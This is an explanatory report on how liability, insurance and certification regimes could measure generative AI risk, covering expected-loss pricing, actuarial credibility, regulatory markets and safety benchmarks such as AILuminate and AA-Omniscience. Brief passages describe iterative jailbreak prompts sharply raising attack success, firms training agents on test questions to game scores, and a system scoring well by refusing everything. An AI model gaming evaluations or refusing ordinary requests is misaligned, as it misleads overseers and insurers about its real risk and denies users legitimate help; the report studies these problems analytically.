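# Measuring the Risks of Generative AI for Liability, Insurance and Certification

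## What a regulator must be able to measure before it can reward safety

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to instructions. A government that wants firms to build and use it safely can prescribe what they must do, or it can let them choose their own precautions while penalizing carelessness and rewarding care. The second approach is called incentive-based regulation, and its three main schemes are liability, insurance and certification. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, insurance charges the firm in advance for the harm it is likely to cause, and certification gives the firm some benefit for passing a check. All three depend on someone being able to tell a safer system, or a more careful firm, from a riskier one.

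Take an online retailer that runs its customer service through an AI agent, meaning a generative AI system that plans and takes actions with little supervision. The retailer is the deployer of the agent, and the company that built the underlying model is its developer. Suppose (all the retailer's figures here are invented) that the agent handles two million conversations a year. Once in every 10,000 it promises a refund that the retailer's policy rules out, and the customer who relies on that promise loses $600 on average. The expected loss is the probability of harm per use, times the cost of a harm, times the amount of use:

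0.0001 × $600 × 2,000,000 = $120,000 a year.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, builds its pricing formula around the same product of probability, cost and use. Keeping these factors separate is useful because they change independently and the evidence for each comes from a different source. A better model lowers the probability of a mistake, a move from selling socks to selling medicines raises its cost, and a busy December raises use. An insurer that knows only the retailer's turnover, the usual stand-in for use, knows little about how many conversations the agent is having.

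A rarer failure happens once in 50 million conversations, when somebody tricks the agent into releasing the customer database, at a cost of $5 million. With two million conversations a year, that is about once in 25 years, so the retailer will almost certainly not see it in a trial run. Yet its expected loss is 0.04 × $5 million, or $200,000 a year, which is more than the 200 false refund promises combined. This brings the total expected loss to $320,000 a year, most of which depends on the failure rate that is hardest to observe.

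### How the money moves

So far the loss falls on the customers. Liability moves it to the retailer, but only where a customer makes a claim and wins. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, read in a chatbot's answer on Air Canada's website that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the same site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the adjudicator rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The chatbot may not have been generative AI at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked.)

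Few people will spend months pursuing an airline for that sum. If ten of the retailer's 200 misled customers claim, the retailer pays $6,000 for $120,000 of harm. The economist Steven Shavell gives the standard remedy, which is to multiply damages by the inverse of the fraction of harm that injurers pay for. Here the multiplier would be 20, but to set it the court has to know how many victims never came forward.

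*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) also sets out what courts must know under the two main liability rules. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm, the best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. For example, if the retailer could pay staff $40,000 a year to approve refund promises, and this cut the false ones from 200 to 80, the check would prevent $72,000 of harm and be worth buying. A second check that cost $50,000 and caught another 50 would prevent only $30,000 of harm, so it would not be worth buying.

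Under strict liability, the injurer always pays for the harm it causes, so the retailer does this sum itself and the court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, the more common rule, the retailer pays only if it took less care than it should have, so the court has to do the sum. To do so, it needs to know the price of the check, how the check affects the failure rate, and what the retailer actually did. Under negligence, the retailer also owes nothing for the 80 false promises that remain once it has bought the first check, so it has no reason to count that $48,000 of harm when it decides how much work to give the agent.

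An insured retailer pays a premium in advance instead of damages after a harm. If the retailer is strictly liable and the insurer can see how much care it takes, the premium before expenses equals *p(x)h*. The staff check then lowers the premium by $72,000, so the retailer buys the check, as it would have done uninsured. If the insurer cannot see the check, the premium does not change and the retailer saves $40,000 by dropping the check.

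Moral hazard is one of three recurring terms for how these arrangements go wrong. It is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, as when the retailer drops the check because its insurer will pay either way.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Nineteenth-century societies that sold life insurance at the same rates regardless of age failed for this reason, and the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) cites them as a warning to American actuaries.

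A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could cause, so liability does not fully deter it. A start-up with $2 million in assets will treat a leak that causes $5 million in damage as if it caused $2 million.

Compulsory insurance is one answer to the start-up's case, because yearly premiums charge the start-up for the whole $5 million leak before any leak has happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to buy cover for damages it would never have to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the matter, but the paper acknowledges that insurance can also increase harm by creating moral hazard. Insurers counter this with deductibles, monitoring, conditions on cover and premiums set for each firm, and insurance reduces harm only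 where these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Most of these measures require the insurer to see what the firm is doing.

Certification rewards a firm for passing a check, without waiting for an accident or a claim. The reward may be a contract, a lower premium, or a safe harbour, which is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated standard. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark came to determine whether equipment was insurable. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) group auditing and certification with insurance and procurement as ways of using financial incentives to steer AI firms, though they do not think that markets alone can protect the public. The weakness of a plain pass is that the retailer, once it has passed, gains nothing more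 by doing better.

Under a direct rule, the regulator would instead order every retailer to have staff approve refund promises, and fine those that did not, whether or not any customer had lost money. But to write a good rule, it must know which precautions are worth having and for which firms. A small shop whose agent holds 10,000 conversations a year has an expected loss of $600 from false promises, so a $40,000 staff check would cost far more than the losses it prevented. Private firms hold most of this kind of knowledge, as *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, observes of generative AI, and governments often lack the expertise to design and enforce a new regime.

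*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with direct rules on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when the regulator knows little about the risk, while the case for rules is stronger when injurers cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Incentives therefore supplement rules more than they compete with them. They let the regulator leave the choice of precautions to the firm, but an insurer, an auditor or a court still has to measure the result.

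### What each reward requires someone to know

What a regulator needs to know varies considerably with the reward it offers, and a measurement too crude for one reward may be good enough for another.

A certifier needs a pass mark it can defend. It must have grounds for thinking that systems that pass cause less harm than systems that fail, but it need not know how much less, or what the harm costs. For the retailer's agent, the mark might be one false promise in 5,000 test conversations. Running the test is fairly easy, but it is hard to justify choosing 5,000 over 1,000 or 50,000.

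A certificate is not enough to set a price. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that executes trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The two might share a model and safeguards but still differ enormously in the losses they are likely to cause.

To offer a premium discount, an insurer needs to know that one retailer is a better risk than another and be confident that this ranking will hold for the length of the policy. The Actuarial Standards Board treats differences in rates as fair when they reflect material differences in expected cost, and it lets actuaries demonstrate the link by correlation, without proof of cause. A ranking identifies which retailer deserves a discount, but to decide whether that retailer should pay 5% less or 40% less, the insurer must also estimate the difference in expected cost in money terms.

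Setting a full premium requires an estimate of the expected loss in dollars. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS, 1988), a professional body for actuaries, defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs", which include the costs of paying claims, settling them, running the business and holding capital. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that starts from expected loss and adjusts it for the system's design, the sector, and correlated loss, the danger that one fault in a shared model will hit many policyholders at once. The formula then divides the result by one minus the profit margin. With no adjustments and a 20% margin, the retailer's expected loss of $320,000 gives a premium of $400,000.

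Pricing the risk is much harder than ranking retailers by it. If everyone has underestimated the probability of a database leak by a factor of ten, the ranking may well still be correct, because the error applies to every retailer. But the retailer's true expected loss would be $2.12 million, and an insurer that charged a premium of $400,000 would sooner or later be in serious trouble.

Liability requires a different kind of knowledge because a court looks back at one event. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. The elements that matter most for measurement are causation and the benchmark of reasonable care.

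Courts require stronger proof of causation than insurers do. An insurer may charge more to firms that use an older model simply because those firms claim more often. A court has to find that a particular system's failure caused a particular person's loss, and a failure rate, however accurate, cannot establish that by itself. It is better evidence of whether the firm took reasonable care, because it bears on what the firm knew or could have found out. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found without a failure rate that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, largely because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. That reasoning was enough for an award of C$650.88, but a defendant facing a $5 million claim would call expert witnesses, and the court would then want to know how often comparable systems fail and what it costs to make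 them fail less.

### The tools, and what to ask of them

Several kinds of tools supply this knowledge. A benchmark scores many systems in the same way on a fixed set of tasks or prompts. A performance evaluation tests how often one system fails under the conditions in which its owner will use it. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, to learn how badly it can. In chaos testing, engineers introduce faults into a system of several agents to see whether the damage spreads. Researchers also run trials with people to observe what users do with a system's answers. Risk models turn such results into estimates of loss. After a system is released, incident databases, court filings and insurers' claims records provide further evidence. Audits examine the firm as well as its software, including who is in charge of AI risk and what happens when something goes wrong, and may lead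 to a certificate.

The same five questions apply to every one of them.

1. Does it measure real harm? Researchers call this validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing they take it to measure. A high score on general knowledge may reveal nothing about false refund promises.

2. Does it repeat? Generative AI can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and developers update their models. If a second test next week would reverse the result, the discount goes to the lucky, and the reward for taking care shrinks.

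3. Does it compare systems fairly? Two agents need the same tasks, the same effort from the testers and the same unit of use. Ten failures in a thousand conversations and ten in a million are different records. The CAS principles ask for a unit of exposure that varies with the hazard and that an outsider can verify.

4. Can anyone turn it into money? A failure rate becomes an expected loss only when someone can attach a cost to the failure and count the uses. A score of 83 out of 100 has no obvious price.

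5. Can a firm game it? Once a score is worth money, firms will work on the score, and some of that work will do nothing for safety. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to rely on verifiable facts that people cannot easily manipulate, and gives eyesight as its example: "blindness" is too loose a category, while vision that lenses can correct to no better than 20/100 is acceptable. An AI developer that has seen the test questions in advance is in the position of a patient who has memorised the eye chart.

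## Economic theory: how measurement error weakens a reward for safety

No test of an AI system is exact, and an insurer that knows this will set a firm's premium somewhere between what the firm's own test results suggest and what the average firm pays. Actuaries have a standard method for choosing the point in between, and that choice determines how much a firm gains by becoming safer.

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for trainee actuaries, illustrate the problem with a driver. The average driver in a large population has one accident every five years, but a driver picked at random has had three in the last five. Charging for 0.6 accidents a year would treat bad luck as bad driving, and charging for 0.2 would ignore the record. The actuary's answer is a weighted average:

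premium = Z × the firm's own estimated loss + (1 − Z) × the group average.

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1, and the premium here leaves out expenses and profit.

### Where the weight comes from

Suppose that a firm's true expected loss differs from the group average by *d*, and that the insurer's measurement is off by *e*, which is unrelated to *d*. The insurer sees only the sum, *d + e*, and wants the fraction of it that comes closest to *d*. If V is the variance of *d* across firms and N is the variance of *e*, then using a fraction Z gives an average squared error of

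(1 − Z)²V + Z²N.

The term with V is the price of ignoring real differences between firms, and the term with N is the price of charging for noise. Their sum is smallest when

Z = V ÷ (V + N).

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the same formula with N divided by the number of observations, because averaging several independent measurements cancels some of the noise.

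Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer covers many travel agencies whose AI agents book flights. The agencies' true expected losses average $250,000 a year with a standard deviation of $100,000, while the error in a single assessment has a standard deviation of $200,000. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in thousands of dollars Z = 100² ÷ (100² + 200²) = 0.2. Two independent assessments raise Z to 0.33, and four raise it to 0.5.

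One of these agencies can buy a control, say a second system that checks every booking against the customer's request. It costs $60,000 a year and cuts the agency's expected loss from $300,000 to $100,000, so it is plainly worth having. But the premium falls by only Z × $200,000, and the agency will buy the control only if

Z × $200,000 > $60,000, or Z > 0.3.

After a single assessment, the control would reduce the premium from $260,000 to $220,000, so the agency would spend $60,000 to save $40,000. After two assessments, the saving would be $67,000, which is more than the control costs. For this agency, the second assessment is worth buying at any price below $140,000, the net benefit of the control.

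The threshold is the cost of the control divided by the loss it prevents. If the same control cost $10,000, a Z of 0.05 would be enough for the agency to buy it. At $150,000, the control would still prevent more harm than it cost, but the agency would not buy it unless Z exceeded 0.75. Noisy measurement therefore mainly discourages precautions that are expensive relative to the loss they prevent.

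An insurer could ignore the formula and set Z at 0.35 after one assessment, to get the control installed. But a measurement error of $200,000 would then move the premium by $70,000 instead of $40,000, and agencies whose assessment had overstated their risk would look for another insurer.

Leaving part of the loss with the agency works better. If the agency pays a fifth of every loss itself, the control saves it $40,000 in those payments and another $32,000 in premium (0.2 × $160,000). The total of $72,000 is enough to justify the control even after a single assessment. But the agency must be able to pay its fifth, so this arrangement adds little incentive to prevent a loss that would bankrupt it.

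### How much evidence it takes

Z rises slowly as claims accumulate. Under an older method, classical credibility, the insurer relies entirely on a firm's record once it contains a set number of claims. Mahler and Dean report that actuaries commonly use 1,082, the number at which the observed claim frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. The online retailer in the previous section faced ten claims a year over false refund promises, so it would reach this standard after 108 years. After one year, the usual square-root rule would give its record a weight of about 0.1. Its database leak happens once in 25 years, so reaching the standard for leaks would take 27,000 years. An insurer that pooled a thousand such retailers would still need 27 years of leaks to estimate the group average this well, and the agents would be very different by then.

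Estimating the average size of claims can take even longer than estimating their frequency. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their mean, which is plausible when a few leaks cost millions, the insurer needs nine times as many claims to estimate the average size as to estimate the frequency.

Tests produce evidence much faster. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the lack of historical losses matters little, partly because testers can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with an early nuclear power station. For example, a travel agency could run 50,000 simulated bookings in an afternoon.

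But repetition removes only the noise that changes from one run to the next. If the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, every run contains the same error, and some agencies will benefit from it more than others. If such errors have a standard deviation of $160,000 across agencies, Z cannot exceed 100² ÷ (100² + 160²), or 0.28, however many bookings the agency simulates. The agency will still not adopt the $60,000 control unless the test is made more valid.

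### Buying a better score

So far the agency has been able to improve its score only by becoming safer. Suppose it can also train its agent on the likely test questions for $10,000. This training raises the score by the same amount as the $60,000 control would, but doesn't make the agent safer. If the agency already has the control, the training doesn't raise its score any further.

With Z at 0.5, either purchase lowers the premium by $100,000. The agency gains $40,000 from the control and $90,000 from the training, so it buys the training and games the test. Raising Z does not help, because the training is $50,000 cheaper at every value of Z. When Z is between 0.05 and 0.3, gaming the test is profitable but the control would lose the agency money.

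The insurer collects $100,000 less for a risk that has not changed. If many agencies do the same, the insurer will find that good scores no longer predict low losses and will cut Z. An agency that bought the real control will then lose part of its reward. To make the control the better buy, the insurer must add more than $50,000 to the expected cost of gaming. If an inspection has a one in ten chance of discovering the training, the penalty must exceed $500,000. Refusing to pay a claim might be a penalty of that size, but only for an agency that expects to make a claim.

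A reward can distort effort even when nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. When more effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better with a weak reward or a flat wage.

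The online retailer is in this position if its premium depends on false refund promises, which a tester can count, but not on the risk of a database leak. Suppose it moves engineers from security to refunds, which halves the false promises but makes a leak 50% more likely. The measured loss falls by $60,000 a year and the unmeasured loss rises by $100,000, so the retailer gets a discount even though its total loss has risen by $40,000. A low Z can therefore be right even for a precise measurement, if the measurement covers only part of the harm.

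Liability insurers have a similar difficulty with their claims records, because a firm can reduce its liability without reducing harm. Trout gives the example of a firm that destroys the records of its negligence, and considers this gap between liability and harm the most severe way insurance can fail as a regulator. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by the insurer have sometimes stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The policyholder then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout's remedies are disclosure rules, which make incidents harder to conceal, and strict liability, which makes hiding negligence pointless because the firm is liable whether or not it was negligent.

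### When insurance reduces harm anyway

With Z at 0.2, insurance makes the travel agency less careful than if it were uninsured and certain to pay for all the harm it caused. In that case, it would have counted the full $200,000 and bought the control. If the agency had so little money that it expected to pay only a tenth of its liabilities before going bankrupt, the control would be worth $20,000 to it without insurance. With compulsory insurance and two assessments, the control would be worth $67,000, and the agency would buy it. In this simple model, insurance makes a firm more careful whenever Z is greater than the share of its liability that the firm would otherwise consider.

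Trout's article of December 2025 offers a fuller test, which first looks for distortions that keep a firm from taking enough care. These include inability to pay, the prospect of a government bailout, competition in which firms lose out by slowing down, safety research that rivals can copy without paying, and overconfident founders. If none of these is present, insurers have nothing to correct. Trout expects them to have less to correct where the victims are a firm's own customers, who can go elsewhere, and the most where the victims are outsiders and the losses are rare and enormous.

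Whether insurers would correct the distortions depends on the kind of policyholder, risk, insurer and market. Only a large policy justifies sending an engineer. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. With most new risks, insurers sell limited cover and use the resulting claims to work out the price. They cannot do this if the first claim could ruin them. Specialised insurers tend to prevent losses better than general ones. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, also tend to do better.

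Trout applies this test to the companies that build the most capable AI models and recommends a narrow mandate. Only the few leading developers would have to insure, each for around $2 billion or more, and only against named catastrophic risks. They could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The government would encourage them to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers cover them through a joint pool, at higher premiums, if they did not. Trout thinks a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would spread their efforts over many small policies and the largest developers would insure themselves.

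Trout did this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which competes to provide AI cover, and the company did not pay for it. The argument relies mostly on economic theory and does not estimate how large any of the corrections would be. A $2 billion policy does little about inability to pay when the developer already has far more than $2 billion to lose, so for the richest companies the case has to rest on the race for market share, copied research and overconfidence. The cover would also be hard to find. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for policies much above $500 million, so the proposal needs a mutual or a pool.

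### The case against insurers as regulators

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout answers, doubt that insurers regulate much. They argue that most of what insurers do to keep policyholders careful only reduces the carelessness that insurance itself causes by covering their losses. They regard a deductible, for instance, as simply the absence of insurance. On this view, the travel agency that pays a fifth of its losses is more careful because it is uninsured for that fifth, so the insurer deserves no credit. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour.

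Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that an insurer that spends money on making a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can charge a lower premium because it did not pay for the improvement. Trout accepts this point, which is one reason to prefer a single specialised insurer to a competitive market.

The optimistic view that Abraham and Schwarcz attack comes largely from Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. In a Cato Institute article, they argue that regulating behaviour takes costly information, and that government regulators generally have no advantage in getting that information and are not paid by results. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat are more suspicious of insurers than Abraham and Schwarcz are. They argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers as a group can profit from risks staying high, since safer customers need less insurance.

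Abraham and Schwarcz have the stronger argument for a solvent firm with ordinary claims, because such a firm already takes nearly all of its liability into account and Z cannot be greater than 1. For catastrophes, a much lower Z would be enough, because a firm may be ignoring most of the potential loss. But catastrophes also produce the fewest claims, so an insurer that relied on claims would have a Z close to zero.

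An insurer can avoid relying on claims by refusing to cover firms that lack a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). It then needs to know only that the safeguard works and that the firm has it, which is much less than it needs to know to set a price. Even crude pricing may restrain how much risky activity firms undertake, as Trout puts it, while failing to make them more careful. With Z at zero, the retailer's $400,000 premium still comes to 20 cents for each of its two million conversations, so the retailer has a reason not to give the agent conversations that are worth less than that.

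### Paying private regulators to catch unsafe firms

Somebody other than the insurer can do the measuring. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company has to hire one of them. The government then has to decide what to reward the regulators for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to show that paying them for each unsafe company they catch backfires.

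In the main example, a private regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs it one unit of profit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. If it doesn't invest, it spends nothing and catches nobody. The companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to be safe. If good tests are enough to deter them, and the government has 1.2 units to offer for each company regulated, the regulator's profit depends on how the government pays.

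| When the government pays 1.2 | Regulator invests, companies are safe | Regulator does not invest, companies are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| For each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| In every case | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A regulator paid by bounty loses money by investing in good tests, because the tests deter companies from misbehaving and leave it with nobody to catch. A larger bounty would not change this. A flat fee also fails, since the regulator can collect it without doing any work. Only the last arrangement, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, makes investing the better choice, and it does so whenever the payment exceeds the one unit that good tests cost.

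Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. With bounties, the regulators stopped investing and the companies stayed unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invested, because regulators sometimes grew complacent once the companies were behaving well. A payment of 1.2 also doesn't help much if the companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, because a regulator that invested would lose its payment so often that it would be better off not investing.

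The numbers in the model are assumptions, not estimates from any real market. In practice, the government cannot withhold payment for a missed company unless it finds out about that company some other way. Bova and colleagues accept that it would need to keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also find that a reward large enough to make regulators invest in every case would slow down companies whose risks were too low to justify it.

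### Harms that nobody has forecast

An insurer can give weight only to failures it has thought to measure. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that generative AI will cause some harms that no assessment could have included. Most AI regulation so far is based on risk management, which assumes that someone can list the possible outcomes in advance. But generative AI adapts and varies without limit, and nobody fully understands it or the social systems in which people use it. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that the law should concentrate on remedying it afterwards.

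The credibility formula can't correct for a failure that nobody has thought of. Both the firm's own estimate and the group average omit it, so combining them also omits it, whatever the value of Z.

One reply is that insurers do not need a complete list, because they can charge extra for what they don't know. Trout expects that an insurer asked to cover a new kind of AI catastrophe would either refuse or charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year. For $100 million of cover, that is over $10 million, whereas a typical cyber policy of that size costs between $50,000 and $500,000. Howell too prefers insurance to risk-management rules. A broadly worded policy pays for a harm that nobody foresaw, even though nobody could have priced it correctly.

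Trout's review of the history finds that insurers have priced risks fairly well when they knew of them and were unsure only of the odds, but have done badly with risks they had not considered at all. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many insurers limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout therefore wants insurers and governments to search systematically for new threats, because insurers can begin to price a danger once someone has identified it.

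An extra charge for ignorance also has little effect on how careful firms are. If every travel agency pays the same charge, they all have a reason to use their AI agents less, but not to use them more safely. An insurer could lower the charge for firms that limit the damage any failure can do, whatever its cause. For example, an unforeseen fault will do less damage if an agent needs a person's approval to spend more than $1,000, or can open only the records of the customer it is serving. The insurer can check both limits without predicting the fault.

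## Benchmarks: comparing models on the same questions

The cheapest evidence an insurer can get about an AI system is a published score, and most published scores come from benchmarks. To build a safety benchmark, researchers list the hazards they care about, write prompts that might draw a harmful answer, choose a grader (usually another AI model) to judge the answers, and combine the judgements into a score. Each of these choices can change which system scores best.

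Researchers have made far more safety benchmarks than developers use. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 published since 2018, only 12 of which had appeared in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. Developers picked their own tests, so their customers could not compare the results. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. AILuminate, which reports results as grades from Poor to Excellent, is the benchmark closest to a certificate.

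### How AILuminate arrives at a grade

MLCommons, the non-profit that runs AILuminate, grew out of a project to measure the speed of machine-learning systems. The group that designs the test includes people from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and many other organisations. The test covers twelve hazards, ranging from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation, breaches of privacy and unqualified advice on health, law or money (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The official version contains 1,000 prompts for each hazard, 12,000 in all, which MLCommons keeps secret. Developers can prepare with a practice test of the same size.

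Each prompt imitates either a naive user, who asks outright for something harmful, or a slightly cunning one, who might claim to be a safety researcher. The system receives one prompt and gives one answer. No prompt imitates an expert who keeps changing the attack until it works, though such an expert would do much more damage. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval for MLCommons, fewer than five rounds of adjustment raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78%.

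The grader is a panel of language models. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that three people had each labelled as acceptable or not. It keeps the panel's make-up and voting rule secret, because a developer with a copy of the grader could use it to filter out every answer that would fail. On questions about health, law, money and elections, the grader checks only whether advice comes with a disclaimer, so wrong advice passes if it has one.

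The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules, and the grade depends mostly on how it compares with a reference score. For the reference, MLCommons uses the second-best score among fairly small models (under 15 billion parameters) that anyone can download. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 4%.

| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
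| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | Three times the reference rate or more | 12% or more |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems in English. Four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none reached Excellent. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when it ran with an output filter, so a grade can reflect a precaution the deployer adds as well as the choice of model. But all 15 systems date from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced with newer models.

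The safety test is still in its first version, which MLCommons labels v1.0 in some places and v1.1 in others. It issues grades in English and French. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that by mid-2026 the wider AILuminate family had grown to 59,624 prompts and 109 models. It included a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, but the test for agents was still in development. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, and that jailbreaks made every model in the test less safe.

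### How far to trust a grade

Because the grades are relative, a system graded Very Good can still have a high failure rate. In the draft Chinese test in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system could give violating answers to 22.8% of the prompts about violent crime and still earn Very Good for that hazard, because the reference rate was about 46%. For weapons of mass destruction, the reference rate was about 60%. The threshold for Poor is three times the reference rate, which in this case is more than 100%, so practically no system could be graded Poor. The draft is unfinished and the English rates may be much lower, but an insurer should still ask for the percentage behind any grade.

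Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader the largest source of error they have observed. They designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it raises many false alarms. The margin of error around a result can span several grades. They argue that false alarms affect the grades less than the scores, because the reference system's score contains the same kind of false alarms.

Using the same grader for every system preserves their order better than the gaps between them. Suppose the grader catches every harmful answer but also marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful (an invented rate). If the reference system gives 120 harmful answers out of 12,000 and a rival gives 60, the grader would report 358 harmful answers for the reference system and 299 for the rival. The rival's measured rate would be 84% of the reference rate instead of half, so it would get a Good instead of a Very Good.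 A system that gave no harmful answers would still have a measured rate of 2%, which is too high for an Excellent.

The choice of prompts adds chance error, which matters much more for a single hazard than for the overall grade. A system that truly fails on 0.2% of prompts has twice the failure rate allowed for Excellent. Even with a perfect grader, it would score within the limit by chance about 41% of the time on the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, but less than 1% of the time on all 12,000 prompts.

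A system could also earn a high grade by refusing to answer anything. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges this but describes such a system as an outlier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), from a firm that tests AI models, introduced a newer benchmark on 1 December 2026 that addresses this problem. The benchmark, called the Safety Index, combines five tests. A model's score rises when it refuses harmful requests and when it answers harmless ones of the same type, but refusing harmful requests counts for more.

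For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy. Its scores are also not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis tests commercial models as their developers serve them but runs downloadable models without separate safety filters. This makes sense for judging what a determined criminal could do, since a criminal would leave the filters off, but it is unfair to a retailer that uses a downloadable model with filters on.

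### What a hallucination rate counts

The online retailer's agent is far more likely to invent a refund policy than to help a terrorist, so a test of factual reliability comes closer to its everyday risk. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe such a test, which Artificial Analysis also runs. It began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search engine or documents to consult, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. An AI grader then sorts the responses into correct, partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The headline figure is

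hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It can differ greatly from the share of all answers that are wrong.

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a knowledgeable model might get 800 right, get 120 wrong and decline 80, for a hallucination rate of 120 ÷ (120 + 80), or 60%. A more cautious model might get 400 right, get 180 wrong and decline 420, for a rate of 180 ÷ (180 + 420), or 30%. The cautious model has half the hallucination rate but gives 60 more wrong answers, so an insurer that based premiums on the rate would give the discount to the wrong model.

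The first published results show how much the denominator matters. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so they gave wrong answers to about 49% and 39% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22%.

Hallucination rates still differ widely among leading models. In results that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra would make fewer false statements than Carbon only if it missed less than a fifth as many questions.

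The test's overall scores barely changed when Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a current version with 3,000 questions, which each model takes once. The test measures memory, but the retailer's agent can look up the refund policy, so its safety depends on whether it reads the policy correctly. The formula also counts every wrong answer equally, whether acting on it would cost a customer nothing or $600.

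### Whether safety scores measure safety

Benchmarks often don't match the quality they are supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Many of the benchmarks set out to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

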